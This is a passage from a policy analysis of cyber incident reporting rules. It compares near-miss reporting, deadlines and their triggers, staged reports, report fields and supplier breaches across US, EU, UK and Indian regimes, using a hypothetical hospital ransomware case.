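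The attempts reported in 2024 were also closer to routine probing than to the precursors FERC wanted. One utility received 20 alerts about failed log-ins under the same username from addresses in Wyoming and Florida. Another reported two waves of password guessing a month apart, and the second locked about 20 accounts. At the third utility, a firewall blocked a foreign address that was scanning the control network. After four years, NERC still had too few reports to establish any trend in attack methods.

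### Why so few?

By the third quarter of 2021 the new standard had not noticeably changed the number of reports, so NERC began a study and questioned roughly 30 utilities. NERC's *CIP-008-6 Effectiveness Study Summary* (2022) found that most had advanced detection tools and well-trained staff. It attributed the lack of change to the standard's wording, which allows subjective criteria for attempts. A utility can therefore comply fully while reporting almost nothing. The study also noted that most utilities leave some discretion to their staff.

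Some utilities may also be classifying real compromises too leniently. The notes of NERC's *Project 2022-05 Modifications to CIP-008 Reporting Threshold Drafting Team Meeting* (2025) mention events that were not treated as compromises because they had not affected the grid. An effect on the grid was roughly the old test, which FERC had told NERC to broaden.

A more innocent explanation is that serious attempts on the covered systems may be rare. *A collective effort to share malicious cyber activity benefits all*, from MRO, one of the regional bodies that work with NERC, argues that the standard covers only the most critical systems, while attackers mostly go after easier targets. Nobody has an independent count of these attempts, so the evidence can't show how much each explanation contributes. But a total of 17 from hundreds of utilities over five years is hard to attribute to rarity alone,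 given how loosely the standard defines an attempt.

NERC's staff recommended a minimum definition of an attempt, but not one so strict that utilities would have to report every port scan and phishing email. Progress has been slow. The study came out in June 2022, and the first ballot on a revised threshold was due to close on September 23, 2026 (Coyne, 2026, *Standards Update*).

### Near misses in European and British law

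NIS2 defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised data or services but was prevented or did not materialize. Organizations may report near misses but don't have to, and a voluntary report must not create obligations they wouldn't otherwise have had. The line between near misses and incidents that must be reported is not always clear in practice, because the mandatory duty covers any significant incident "capable of causing" severe disruption. An intrusion into a water plant's controls could meet that test before the intruder changes anything.

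The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would define an incident as an event capable of having an adverse effect, but would mostly require reports only when a significant impact has occurred or is likely. Data centers would also have to report incidents that "could have had" a significant impact. If data center staff found an intruder with full control of the cooling system and removed the intruder within an hour, the operator would probably have to report it because harm could have happened, even though it was no longer likely.

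Baroness Neville-Jones has proposed amendments in the House of Lords that would delete "could have had" and replace "capable of having" with "likely to have". According to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), the bill was due to enter committee there on September 1, 2026, final approval was expected late that year, and most practical effects were not expected until around 2028. It will be years before anyone can compare British results with those from the power grid.

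### How aviation gets 100,000 reports a year

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous chart and clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident at the same place. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

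The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a reporting program of its own in 1975. It got few reports, because pilots did not trust the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots, controllers, mechanics and others.

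A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude, for example, sends NASA a form describing what happened. NASA's analysts read it and may call the pilot with questions. They then date-stamp the strip of the form that has the pilot's name on it, return it to the pilot, and keep no copy. They remove other identifying details before adding the account to a public database. If the report reveals an urgent hazard, such as a confusing runway sign, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

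FAA rules bar the agency from using these reports for enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. The FAA can still learn of the violation in another way, such as from radar, and record it against the pilot. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the license if the pilot meets four conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, no accident and no lack of competence;
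- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot sent the report within ten days.

The stamped strip is the pilot's proof of having reported in time.

This record is good evidence that people will report near misses in large numbers when it is safe to do so. It is weaker evidence of how often near misses happen, because people choose whether to report and many do so mainly to protect their licenses. The system also receives noise. NASA pays experienced analysts to read every report, and they process only some of them in full.

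### Would companies respond to the same offer?

The pilot's immunity is valuable because the FAA may find out anyway. If a suspension would cost a pilot $30,000 in lost pay, and there is a 10% chance the FAA would impose one, filling in the form is worth $3,000. But if a utility quietly blocks an intruder, outsiders will almost certainly never hear of it, so there is hardly any penalty for a regulator to waive.

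Companies are also harder to keep anonymous than flight crews. Thousands of crews fly similar aircraft into the same airports, but a description of an attack on a large dam's control system may identify the owner even without a name. Fear of regulators is also only one reason companies keep quiet. A near miss leaves few victims to sue, but news of it could still alarm customers.

Aviation offers some evidence that companies can respond to immunity. Under a separate FAA program, an airline can avoid a fine by disclosing its own violation before the agency learns of it, stopping the violation and fixing the cause. Airlines do use the program, but FAA inspectors visit them regularly, so an airline that keeps quiet runs a real risk of discovery. Cyber regulators rarely have that kind of access, so immunity alone would probably bring them far fewer reports.

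Another option is to take reports from employees. Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed nine safety-critical industries in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* and found that the FAA runs at least eight voluntary programs for different groups of aviation workers. They also found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals tend to require opposite designs. But a hospital's security engineer, unlike a pilot, has no government license to protect. The engineer mainly fears being fired for revealing the employer's secrets, and a regulator's promise not to punish the hospital would not prevent that.

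### The incentive not to look

If companies won't volunteer near misses, the government could require them to report. The main argument for doing so, as with the TWA crash, is that the sequence of events behind the next disaster may already have happened somewhere without doing harm. In the nuclear industry, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio in September 1977, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. They recovered in time, but eighteen months later much the same sequence led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The regulator knew about the Davis-Besse event, but the analysis and the warning to other operators failed, so a duty to report would not have been enough.

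Experience with the power grid offers little support for two of the objections to requiring reports of failed attacks and near misses, noise and cost. FERC estimated that each report would take 12 hours of work, or $972, and utilities have filed very few. A stricter definition of what must be reported might change that.

A more serious objection is that companies can only report what they detect, so a duty to report attempts makes detection more expensive. Suppose a utility faces 40 serious attempts a year and notices 10 of them. Better monitoring would cost $100,000 a year, catch 20 more and prevent losses of $150,000, for a gain of $50,000. Reporting the 20 extra attempts would cost about $19,000 at FERC's rate, and the monitoring would still be worth buying. But if each report also carried a 1% chance of an investigation costing $300,000, the extra reports would add another $60,000 in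 expected costs, and the utility would lose about $29,000 a year by buying the monitoring.

In this example, most of the harm comes from what regulators might do with the reports, and limits on their use would remove that harm. It is unclear whether real companies cut back on monitoring for this reason. Evidence from the power grid is little help, because a separate standard requires utilities to record failed log-ins, so they can't simply stop looking. They can still decide that what they have seen is not an attempt, which is consistent with what NERC found.

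The case for mandatory reporting is strongest for intrusions that succeed but cause no harm. They show that a defense has failed, and a rule can define them by facts that are fairly easy to check, such as whether an outsider gained administrator rights on an important system. Blocked attempts are harder to define, and voluntary reporting with legal protection seems better for them until someone shows that a stricter definition works. Companies don't need to report routine probing, since security software can share hostile addresses automatically. Even a duty limited to harmless intrusions would need a logging requirement like the power grid's, because otherwise the companies with the weakest monitoring would detect and report the fewest.

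## How soon should a report be due?

Every reporting deadline has a trigger, which is the moment that starts the clock, and a length, such as 72 hours. Commenters on CISA's proposal objected to both, according to *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. The trigger often matters more, although lengths are easier to compare across laws. For instance, a North American utility has one hour to report that attackers have compromised a critical system, but the hour starts when the utility determines that this has happened, so a utility that takes three weeks to decide can still report on time.

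### What starts the clock

Under NIS2, the reporting period starts when an organization becomes aware of a significant incident. That could mean when a technician sees an alert, or a week later, when the head of security reads the technician's note. Under the EU's regulation for digital businesses, a company is aware once a first assessment has given it a reasonable degree of certainty. The company must make that assessment promptly, but it can still gain time by leaving alerts unread or by calling an intrusion a "suspicious event" for a few days.

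Under CIRCIA, the clock starts when a company reasonably believes that a substantial incident has occurred. JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data* explains that this leaves time for experts to make a brief preliminary assessment. CISA's proposal says the assessment should usually take hours rather than days, and that technical staff rather than executives should make it. Sometimes no assessment is necessary, as when a ransom note appears on a locked screen. A company can delay the deadline by arguing that the early signs did not yet point to a *substantial* incident. But because the belief only has to be reasonable, an official who reads the logs afterwards can argue that the company should have formed it sooner.

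DORA's first deadline depends on when the financial firm compares the incident with the thresholds and classifies it as major. A bank could put off the classification by waiting for an exact count of affected clients, so DORA adds a second limit of 24 hours from when the bank became aware of the incident. But if the bank classifies the incident as major only after those 24 hours, it has four hours from the classification to report. An exception like this is hard to avoid, because a small fault can grow into a major incident, but it also helps a bank that was slow on purpose.

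The US securities rule has the latest trigger, because its four-day deadline starts only when the company itself decides that the incident is material. Executives or a board committee usually make that decision with their lawyers. The SEC requires them to decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovery but sets no number of days. One of its examples of unreasonable delay is putting off a committee meeting beyond the time it normally takes to convene one. Microsoft took one week to announce an intrusion, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise took six weeks to announce one by the same attackers. Neither missed the deadline, because neither had decided that its incident was material.

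If the clock starts when a company makes a decision, the company controls its own deadline. DORA's second limit is one way to address this. US health privacy rules take another approach. They treat a breach as discovered on the first day the organization would have known about it with reasonable diligence, so it can't delay the deadline by ignoring the signs. CIRCIA's trigger for ransom reports is harder to manipulate than any of these, because a payment has a date and leaves a record.

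### The deadlines compared

| Regime | Trigger | First report due | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's 2022 cyber directions | Noticing the incident, or hearing of it from someone else | 6 hours | Further details within a reasonable time |
| DORA | Classification as major | 4 hours, and at most 24 hours after awareness | Second report 72 hours after the first; final report one month after the second |
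| NIS2 | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours | Fuller report 72 hours after awareness; final report one month after that |
| CIRCIA, incidents | Reasonable belief that a covered incident has occurred | 72 hours | Promptly, whenever substantial new or different information appears |
| CIRCIA, ransoms | Payment | 24 hours | As above |
| US securities rule | Determination that the incident is material | 4 business days, unless the Attorney General grants a delay for national security | Amendment within 4 business days of learning facts missing from the first filing |

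Seventy-two hours has become a common deadline. The EU's main law on personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has used it since 2018. Planned US rules for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information will use it too, according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish* (Starks, 2026).

India's six-hour deadline is extreme. When the directions came out in 2022, eleven international industry groups asked the government to allow 72 hours. The government kept the deadline but explained that an organization need only report what it knows by then and can send the rest later. That makes the rule much more workable, although a victim still has to recognize within six hours that it must report the event.

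### The hospital group's calendar

The hypothetical hospital group from the earlier sections shows how far apart these deadlines can fall. Suppose every regime applied to the group and it filed each report at the last permitted moment. At 8 a.m. on day 10, a Wednesday, staff find the ransom note. The group is now aware of a significant incident and reasonably believes that one has occurred. At 2 p.m. the scheduling system comes back and the group classifies the incident as major. On day 16, a Tuesday, a board committee decides that the incident is material.

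| Due | Report | What the group has learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| Day 10, 2 p.m. | India | Ransomware locked the scheduling system for six hours |
| Day 10, 6 p.m. | DORA, first report | Little more |
| Day 11, 8 a.m. | NIS2, early warning | The odd log-ins on day 9 were probably the attackers |
| Day 13, 8 a.m. | NIS2, fuller report; CIRCIA, incident report | The attackers copied 120,000 patient records |
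| Day 13, 6 p.m. | DORA, second report | Little more |
| Day 15 | CIRCIA, ransom report | How much the group paid, and to what account |
| Day 22 | US securities filing | A rough estimate of costs and lawsuits |
| Soon after day 40 | CIRCIA, supplemental report | The attackers came in through the IT provider |
| About day 43 | NIS2 and DORA, final reports | Little more |

Here the securities rule's report is due nine days after NIS2's, although their time limits of four business days and 72 hours look similar. Six of those days arise because NIS2's limit runs from when the group became aware of the incident, on day 10, while the securities rule's runs from when it decided the incident was material, on day 16. The other three arise because the securities rule's limit is longer and includes a weekend.

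The calendar also shows a limit of fast reporting. Other hospitals that use the same IT provider most need to know how the attackers got in, and the group doesn't find that out until day 40. If a form requires the answer within a few days, the group will have to guess. An early report can still help indirectly. If two hospitals describe similar log-ins in the same week and name the same IT provider, an analyst at CISA may see the connection before either hospital does.

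### What a day of delay costs

The right length depends on how three quantities change after discovery. A warning loses value as the attackers reach more victims. The report becomes more accurate as the investigation goes on. And writing it costs most in the first hours, when the people who understand the attack are also the ones trying to stop it. As a simple model:

net value of a report = value of an immediate, accurate warning × share of that value left × chance that the report is good enough to act on − cost of taking responders away

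In the table, an immediate and accurate warning is worth $2 million, as in the earlier examples. The other inputs are also invented. The warning loses half its value every three days in the fourth column and every day in the last column.

| Report sent after | Chance it is good enough | Cost of diverted work | Net value if attackers spread slowly | Net value if they spread fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
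| 6 hours | 20% | $200,000 | $180,000 | $140,000 |
| 1 day | 50% | $100,000 | $690,000 | $400,000 |
| 3 days | 80% | $30,000 | $770,000 | $170,000 |
| 10 days | 95% | $10,000 | $180,000 | −$8,000 |

Three days is the best of these deadlines against the slower attackers, with one day close behind. Against the faster ones, one day is clearly better. A legislature has to choose without knowing which kind of attack comes next, and in this example one day is the safer choice, because compared with three days it loses only $80,000 in the slow case and gains $230,000 in the fast one. Six hours does badly in both cases, mainly because a victim knows so little by then. The result would therefore change if the government wanted reports only so that it could send help.

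The model leaves out the time officials take to act on a report, which matters just as much. If an agency needs a week to turn reports into warnings, cutting the deadline from three days to one shortens the total wait only from ten days to eight.

### Reporting in stages

Staged reporting avoids the need for a single deadline by requiring a short notice first and the details later. In the slow case above, suppose the group sends a short notice after one day and a full report after three. The notice costs only $20,000 because it is brief, and it has the same 50% chance of being good enough, which is worth about $790,000. The full report costs $30,000 and helps in another 30% of cases, which adds $300,000. After costs, the two reports are worth $1.04 million, compared with $770,000 for the best single report.

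This works only if the first notice is short. For NIS2's early warning, an organization only has to state whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The directive's preamble adds that reporting should not take resources away from handling the incident. CISA's proposal has no such first step. It requires one fairly full report within 72 hours and relies on supplemental reports for whatever is missing. At the town halls in June 2026, participants objected to the 72-hour deadline and to how much information they would have to gather by then. CISA replied that a company with few details could file what it had and add to it later. Fein and colleagues think the agency may be willing to ask for less to keep reports fast.

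The EU and the US also differ on what prompts the later reports. DORA sets fixed dates, and a bank must send its second report even if nothing has changed. Officials know when to expect each report, but some reports will contain nothing new. CIRCIA instead requires a supplemental report when substantial new information appears, and the duty continues until the company tells CISA that it has fully resolved the incident. Companies send fewer empty reports under this rule, but they have to judge what counts as substantial, which creates some of the same problems as a vague threshold. A fixed final report combined with a duty to send urgent news sooner seems better than either alone.

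Reporting in stages adds paperwork, especially for companies that already have to report one incident to several agencies. *CIRCIA Harmonization*, by the utility consultancy Ampyx Cyber, says that a panel run by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, heard complaints about such overlaps in 2026. The town hall participants wanted CISA to align its rule with the securities rule and with health privacy law, which allows up to 60 days. Most of this testimony comes from companies and their advisers, who would benefit from lighter duties, and it seldom includes figures. At FERC's assumed 12 hours per report, the hospital group's three reports under CIRCIA would take roughly 36 hours of staff time, which is modest for an organization of its size. The burden would be much heavier if the first 12 hours fell on the two engineers who were restoring the scheduling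 system.

### How often are first reports wrong?

In late 2024 the law firm Paul Hastings reviewed 75 public filings that 48 listed companies had made about cyber incidents since the securities rule took effect. About four in ten of the companies had filed more than once about the same incident. This suggests that many companies did not have all the facts when they first filed. It doesn't mean their first filings were wrong, because the rule requires an amendment when missing facts become available.

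Some early statements turned out badly wrong. Prudential said in February 2024 that it had no evidence that attackers had taken customer data. In March it reported that the breach affected about 36,000 people, and by midyear the figure was over 2.5 million. In its first filing on the Change Healthcare attack, UnitedHealth blamed a hacker with suspected links to a foreign state. About a week later it confirmed that a criminal ransomware gang was responsible. If an agency had warned hospitals based on that first filing, they might have looked for the wrong attacker.

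Short deadlines lead to such mistakes, but these are probably tolerable if readers know that early reports are provisional. In the staged example above, reporting in two steps is worth $270,000 more than a single report. If one early notice in ten caused a false alarm, a single report would be better only if each false alarm wasted more than $2.7 million. Errors do more harm when the first report is public, because investors may trade on it and journalists will repeat it. That is a reason to set a shorter deadline for confidential reports to the government than for announcements to investors, as US law will once CIRCIA takes effect.

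### The delay before the clock starts

A reporting deadline can't start until the victim notices something. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), an annual review by Google's incident response company, found that intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before, based on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Mandiant attributes the rise to a subset of attackers who stay hidden for longer, often on devices at the edge of a network that don't keep the usual security logs. Detection times vary widely around the median because ransomware gangs announce themselves, while spies may stay hidden for months.

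Other estimates are much higher. IBM's 2025 survey of 600 organizations that had lost data found that they took an average of 181 days to identify a breach and another 60 to contain it. Unlike Mandiant's median, this average can be raised by a few very long intrusions. IBM also relied on interviews with victims, while Mandiant used its own cases. Neither sample represents all companies. Mandiant's, for instance, includes only victims that hired it.

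Both sources suggest that detection typically takes longer than any of the deadlines for a first report. With Mandiant's median, a report filed 72 hours after discovery reaches the government 17 days after the attackers got in. Cutting the deadline to 24 hours would reduce that to 15 days. Keeping the 72-hour deadline but halving the time to discovery through better monitoring would reduce it to 10. A shorter deadline may still be worthwhile, because attackers with a working method often move on to new victims quickly. IBM's figure of 60 days for containment also suggests that a final report due after about a month will sometimes be due too early, which is why NIS2 lets an organization that is still dealing with the incident send a progress report instead.

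### The EU's extra day

The EU is considering a longer deadline for reporting breaches of personal data. Under GDPR, an organization must tell the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this to 96 hours as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The proposal would also limit the duty to higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*.

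The Commission's general aim was to reduce the cost of compliance. Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB and EDPS Back Digital Omnibus Simplification But Warn of Data Protection* explains that the extra day would give organizations more time to gather information, assess the breach and decide whether they must report it. The EU's data protection authorities support this change, though they have criticized other parts of the package. The EDPB, the board that brings these authorities together, says in *Digital Omnibus* that the later deadline and the higher threshold would significantly reduce the burden without affecting the protection of personal data.

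The later deadline by itself will probably change little. Hickman, a lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026), expects "very little difference for most companies", because first reports will still be brief and details will still follow. For example, if the hospital group's 72 hours started on day 12, when investigators found that the records were gone, its report would be due on day 15. A 96-hour deadline would move that to day 16, and the group would have learned almost nothing in between. The higher threshold should matter more. A survey by the law firm DLA Piper counted an average of 363 breach notifications a day across Europe in the year to January 2025, and many of these presumably concerned minor breaches.

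The change could even make reporting slightly more complicated. The Commission did not propose the same extension for NIS2, so an organization that now sends two reports at 72 hours would have one due at 72 hours and another at 96. A common portal would help more with duplicate reports than an extra day. The Commission wanted a single portal for the whole EU, but the member states prefer a national entry point in each country and an EU-level information point, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). A company with customers in several countries may therefore still have to use more than one portal.

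The 96-hour deadline is not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft of the member states' position, kept it, along with the duty to give reasons for a late report. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their final position on October 21, 2026. Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. In *Ranking* (2026), the privacy campaign group noyb counted more than 1,000 amendments from members of the Parliament on GDPR and the related rules on cookies. EU leaders had asked for a deal by the end of 2026, which now looks unlikely. DiarioSabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reported on November 3 that no obligation had changed, so organizations still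 have 72 hours.

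## What should a report contain?

A victim can describe an attack in its own words or choose answers from a list. A written description can include details that nobody thought to ask about. Suppose the hospital group's engineers notice that the intruders opened an old test copy of the scheduling system before touching the live one. No list would include that, but an analyst who reads it in two reports may suspect that the same attackers were behind both.

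Coded fields are better than narratives for counting. If 400 hospitals have reported ransomware and an official wants to know how many of the attacks came through a supplier, a coded field gives the answer at once. With narratives alone, the official would need 100 hours to read the reports at 15 minutes each, and would have to decide whether "vendor", "contractor" and "managed service provider" mean the same thing.

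In its CIRCIA proposal, CISA plans a web form with text boxes, menus and date fields, in which later questions depend on earlier answers. It prefers a form to phone calls partly because victims often have to report long strings, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file, which a listener can easily mistype. The Association of American Railroads warned that a uniform format could unintentionally limit what CISA learns, which is a good reason to keep the text boxes.

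Language models can now code thousands of narratives, so there is less reason to make victims do it than there was when CISA wrote its proposal. But a model can't code a fact that the victim left out, and a menu of codes reminds victims what to mention.

### What CIRCIA would ask for

Congress listed most of the required fields in the law. CISA added a few, such as what the victim has done in response. The table applies the main fields to the hospital group, whose first report is due on the morning of day 13.

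| Field | By day 13 | After investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Name, sector and contact details | Yes | |
| Affected systems, their function and location | The scheduling system and the patient records | Any others the intruders reached |
| Dates | When staff detected the attack | When it began |
| Effect on operations, safety and finances | Six hours without scheduling | Costs |
| Kinds of information taken | Patient records | |
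| Vulnerabilities exploited | No | Yes, about day 40 |
| Security defenses in place | A list | Which ones failed |
| Type of incident and techniques | Ransomware and data theft | How the attackers got in |
| Indicators and copies of malicious software | The ransomware itself | Traces of the earlier intrusion |
| Identity of the attackers | Whatever the ransom note gives | Often little more |
| Response so far, including police and outside help | Yes | Whether it worked |
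| Ransom demand, amount, payment address and outcome | The demand only | The payment by day 15, the outcome later |

Many commenters wanted CISA to require only minimal detail at 72 hours. CISA chose to ask for everything at once because some victims will already know something that could help others. It will generally accept "unknown at this time" if the victim gives that answer in good faith, but the victim has not fully complied until it has supplied all the applicable information it can find out.

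Commenters also proposed shorter or better-organized forms. The US Chamber of Commerce pointed to ten basic items that CISA already recommended sharing, including the date, the type of activity, a narrative and the severity. None of the ten specifically covers how the attackers got in, so a report could include them all and still omit the fact that other hospitals most need. The Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies, suggested three layers: questions for every incident, questions for each type of incident, and optional technical detail. The layered form seems better because a small utility could answer the basic questions without a specialist.

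### Vocabularies, formats and templates

Several organizations have developed standard ways to record incidents. They do different jobs, and one report can use more than one of them.

| Name | What it standardizes | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATT&CK | Names for attackers' techniques | Comparing how attacks worked |
| VERIS | Codes for who did what, to which asset, with what effect | Counting incidents |
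| STIX | A machine-readable format for threat intelligence | Passing indicators between security programs |
| FIRE | Report fields for financial firms | Making reports to different regulators alike |
| DORA template | A binding form for EU financial firms | Reporting major incidents to supervisors |

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, maintains ATT&CK, a catalog of more than 200 techniques that attackers use. ATT&CK groups them by the attacker's immediate goal, or tactic, such as getting in, moving to other machines or stealing data. Defenders can look up a technique and find ways to detect it.

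VERIS comes from the telecommunications company Verizon, which uses it for an annual study of breaches. VERIS describes each incident by its actor, action, asset and attribute. The attribute is the property the asset lost, which can be confidentiality, integrity or availability.

A STIX record of an attack on one hospital might link the fingerprint of a file to a particular kind of ransomware. Another hospital's security software can read the record and start blocking the file automatically. Some commenters wanted CISA to use STIX for incident reports. CISA has postponed automated reporting until it knows how many companies want it, because the system could be expensive to build and badly configured software could send far too many reports.

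The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, published FIRE in 2025. It covers operational failures as well as cyberattacks, and each national authority decides how much of it to adopt. Authorities have no such choice with the DORA template, which an EU bank fills in by stages from the first notice to the final report. The bank describes the attackers' techniques in the second report and gives the root cause and total costs in the last. Staging the fields this way means the bank doesn't have to answer "unknown" to questions that nobody could answer on the first day.

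The United States has tried to standardize fields too. The Department of Homeland Security recommended that federal agencies adopt a model reporting form, according to SecurityWeek's *Incident Response*, and CISA aligned its CIRCIA proposal with that form where it thought this was practical. Common fields could also spare companies from reporting twice. CISA would generally look at whether the fields are "functionally equivalent" when deciding whether a report to another agency can replace the CIRCIA report. If a railroad's regulator doesn't ask which vulnerability the attackers exploited, the railroad may have to file with both agencies.

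### The hospital attack in code

Suppose investigators have finished their work and found that the attackers used a stolen account belonging to the IT provider. An analyst might code the attack like this:

| Event | VERIS | ATT&CK |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers enter through the IT provider | Actor: external. Action: hacking, through a partner's connection | Trusted Relationship |
| Odd log-ins | Action: hacking, with stolen credentials | Valid Accounts |
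| Ransomware encrypts the scheduling system | Action: malware. Asset: server. Attribute: availability, for six hours | Data Encrypted for Impact |
| Attackers copy 120,000 records | Attribute: confidentiality, medical data | A technique under the Exfiltration tactic |
| The group pays | Actor's motive: financial | Financial Theft, which includes extortion |

An official can now count this attack with others like it, and could use the VERIS codes to help determine whether attacks through suppliers expose more medical records than other attacks do. A security team at another hospital could use the ATT&CK codes to help check whether it could detect the same sequence of techniques.

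But neither set of codes names the IT provider, which is what its other customers most need to know. Trusted Relationship covers both a small contractor with one account and a company that runs the networks of fifty hospitals. The codes also leave out the test copy the intruders opened first. An analyst working from the day 13 report would have to leave the first row blank, although that row is the most useful for preventing the next attack.

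### CISA's new voluntary form

In November 2026 CISA introduced a more detailed version of the form it uses for voluntary reports and for some reports that other rules require, and removed duplicate questions. The new form asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering (tricking people), hacking techniques or an insider, and it uses ATT&CK terms for what the victim observed. *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that consistent terms make it easier for CISA to compare reports and find connections between them.

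The change doesn't settle what CIRCIA reports will look like. Mascellino notes that CISA's announcement did not mention CIRCIA. CISA said in a January 2025 Federal Register notice that CIRCIA reports would have their own questions.

CISA's *Prioritized Voluntary Incident Reporting Form Question Set*, a draft of the new form, lets victims select attackers' techniques from the full ATT&CK matrix, choose only a broad category such as Initial Access, or state that they have nothing to report yet. People who don't know ATT&CK can therefore use the form, but some reports will be much less precise than others.

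The draft also shows how hard it is to write good menus. It lists exploiting a vulnerability as an example of both malware and hacking, so two victims of the same attack could choose different types. Its public safety scale is ambiguous for hospitals. A disruption of essential services lasting less than 24 hours counts as "low impact", while the cancellation of hospital care counts as "high impact". If the hospital group canceled appointments during its six-hour outage, it could defend either answer. The number of high-impact incidents would therefore depend partly on how people interpreted the form.

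### Is the detail worth the trouble?

Victims have to gather all this while they are dealing with the attack. One commenter on an earlier draft of the voluntary form asked CISA to cut or change several questions, and CISA partly agreed. It dropped a question about whether the incident had broken any law or policy. It also let ransomware victims group similar machines together instead of describing each one, but still asked for details of any system that had contributed to the damage. This is a sensible distinction, because describing each of 300 identical encrypted laptops adds nothing, while describing the server the attackers used to get in may help others protect theirs.

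CISA's estimates of how long a report takes vary a lot. Its January 2025 notice estimated three hours for a first report and 7.5 for an update, although its total of 52,000 hours for 26,000 first reports implies two hours each. Its estimate for the form introduced in November 2026 is 30 minutes, including the time needed to gather the information, according to Pogorelec. Shortening the form may explain part of the difference. Half an hour seems plausible for a brief report with many unknowns, but not for one that identifies every affected system and technique.

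Detailed reports are also valuable to attackers. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* lists objections to the CIRCIA proposal, including that it would "gather sensitive information from victim companies". The hospital group would have to tell CISA where the affected systems are and which defenses it has. CISA expects thousands of such reports a year, and anyone who stole them would have a guide to the weaknesses of American infrastructure. Storing the reports securely would reduce this risk, and so would asking for less information. To warn others, CISA needs to know which version of a product the attackers exploited, but it seldom needs the server's street address.

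The main argument for requiring detail is that missing answers can make the data useless for comparison. CISA's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions* argues that better questions will help the agency decide which reports to handle first, track attackers' campaigns and give more useful analysis back to victims. That is a forecast, but existing datasets do lack important details. In a 2016 study of the cost of cyber incidents, the economist Sasha Romanosky found usable cost figures for only 921 (about 8%) of the roughly 12,000 events in a commercial database. The Identity Theft Resource Center, a US nonprofit that tracks breach notices, found that about two-thirds of the notices in 2024 omitted how the attack had happened. Both datasets rely heavily on public information, so confidential reports might be more complete.

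Missing answers can make a statistic much less certain. Suppose CISA receives 1,000 ransomware reports, 400 of which say how the attackers got in, and 200 of those name a supplier. Suppliers account for 50% of the attacks with a known route, but their share of all 1,000 could be anywhere from 20%, if none of the other 600 attacks came through a supplier, to 80%, if all of them did. If 900 reports had answered the question and 450 had named a supplier, the range would be 45% to 55%. More reports wouldn't narrow the range if the same proportion left the answer out. It also isn't safe to assume that the missing cases resemble the others, because victims with good logs and expensive investigators are more likely to know the answer.

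This argument favors a few well-answered questions over a long form. A tired engineer who faces 80 questions may guess, and a wrong answer does more harm than a blank because the analyst can't see that it is wrong. Some questions also discourage honesty. In 2025 CISA planned to ask victims to rate how well prepared they had been, from "unprepared" to "well prepared", but the later draft leaves the question out. A hospital that expected a lawsuit would be unlikely to choose the lowest rating.

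Forms should also keep "none" separate from "not known yet". CISA's draft does this for some questions, but its public safety scale puts "no impact" and "unknown impact" in one option. An analyst could not tell an incident that had no effect on public safety from one whose effects nobody had checked. Splitting that option in two would add almost no work for victims.

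## Who reports when a supplier is breached?

The hypothetical hospital group learned only on day 40 that the attackers had come in through its IT provider. The provider could have known much sooner, because its logs would show a stolen account connecting to the group's network at odd hours. But the provider lost no patient records and canceled no appointments, so a law based only on harm might not require it to report anything.

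The supplier often holds most of the evidence while its customers suffer most of the harm, and the law may require only one side to report. If a supplier serves fifty hospitals and each must report, the government may receive fifty accounts of one breach, none of which explains the cause. If only the supplier must report and it misses the breach, the government receives no report.

Lawmakers have tried four designs, and some regimes combine them.

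| Design | Example | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers report to the government | CIRCIA proposal | Shows how far an attack spread | Many reports, few of which explain the cause |
| Suppliers report to the government | NIS2, UK bill | One report from the company with the logs | Misses whatever the supplier hasn't noticed |
| Suppliers warn their customers | US bank rule | Customers can protect themselves | The government depends on customers to pass the news on |
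| Makers report flaws in their products | EU Cyber Resilience Act | Can protect users before anyone attacks them | Tells governments about flaws that have no fix yet |

### Leaving it to the customer

CISA's proposal would require the customer to report. Its supplier branch, unlike the other three, requires no particular level of harm. CISA reasons that attacks through suppliers can have serious national effects even if each customer's loss is minor. It also wants to avoid a "blind spot" in which a covered entity suffers a serious incident but doesn't have to report it because the attack began at another company.

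The supplier has to report only if it is a covered entity and suffers a substantial incident of its own. Harm to its customers can count as such an incident if it adds up to a serious disruption of the supplier's business. CISA gives the example of a small hospital that can't operate because ransomware has hit the company that runs its medical records software. The hospital would have to report, and the software company might have to as well.

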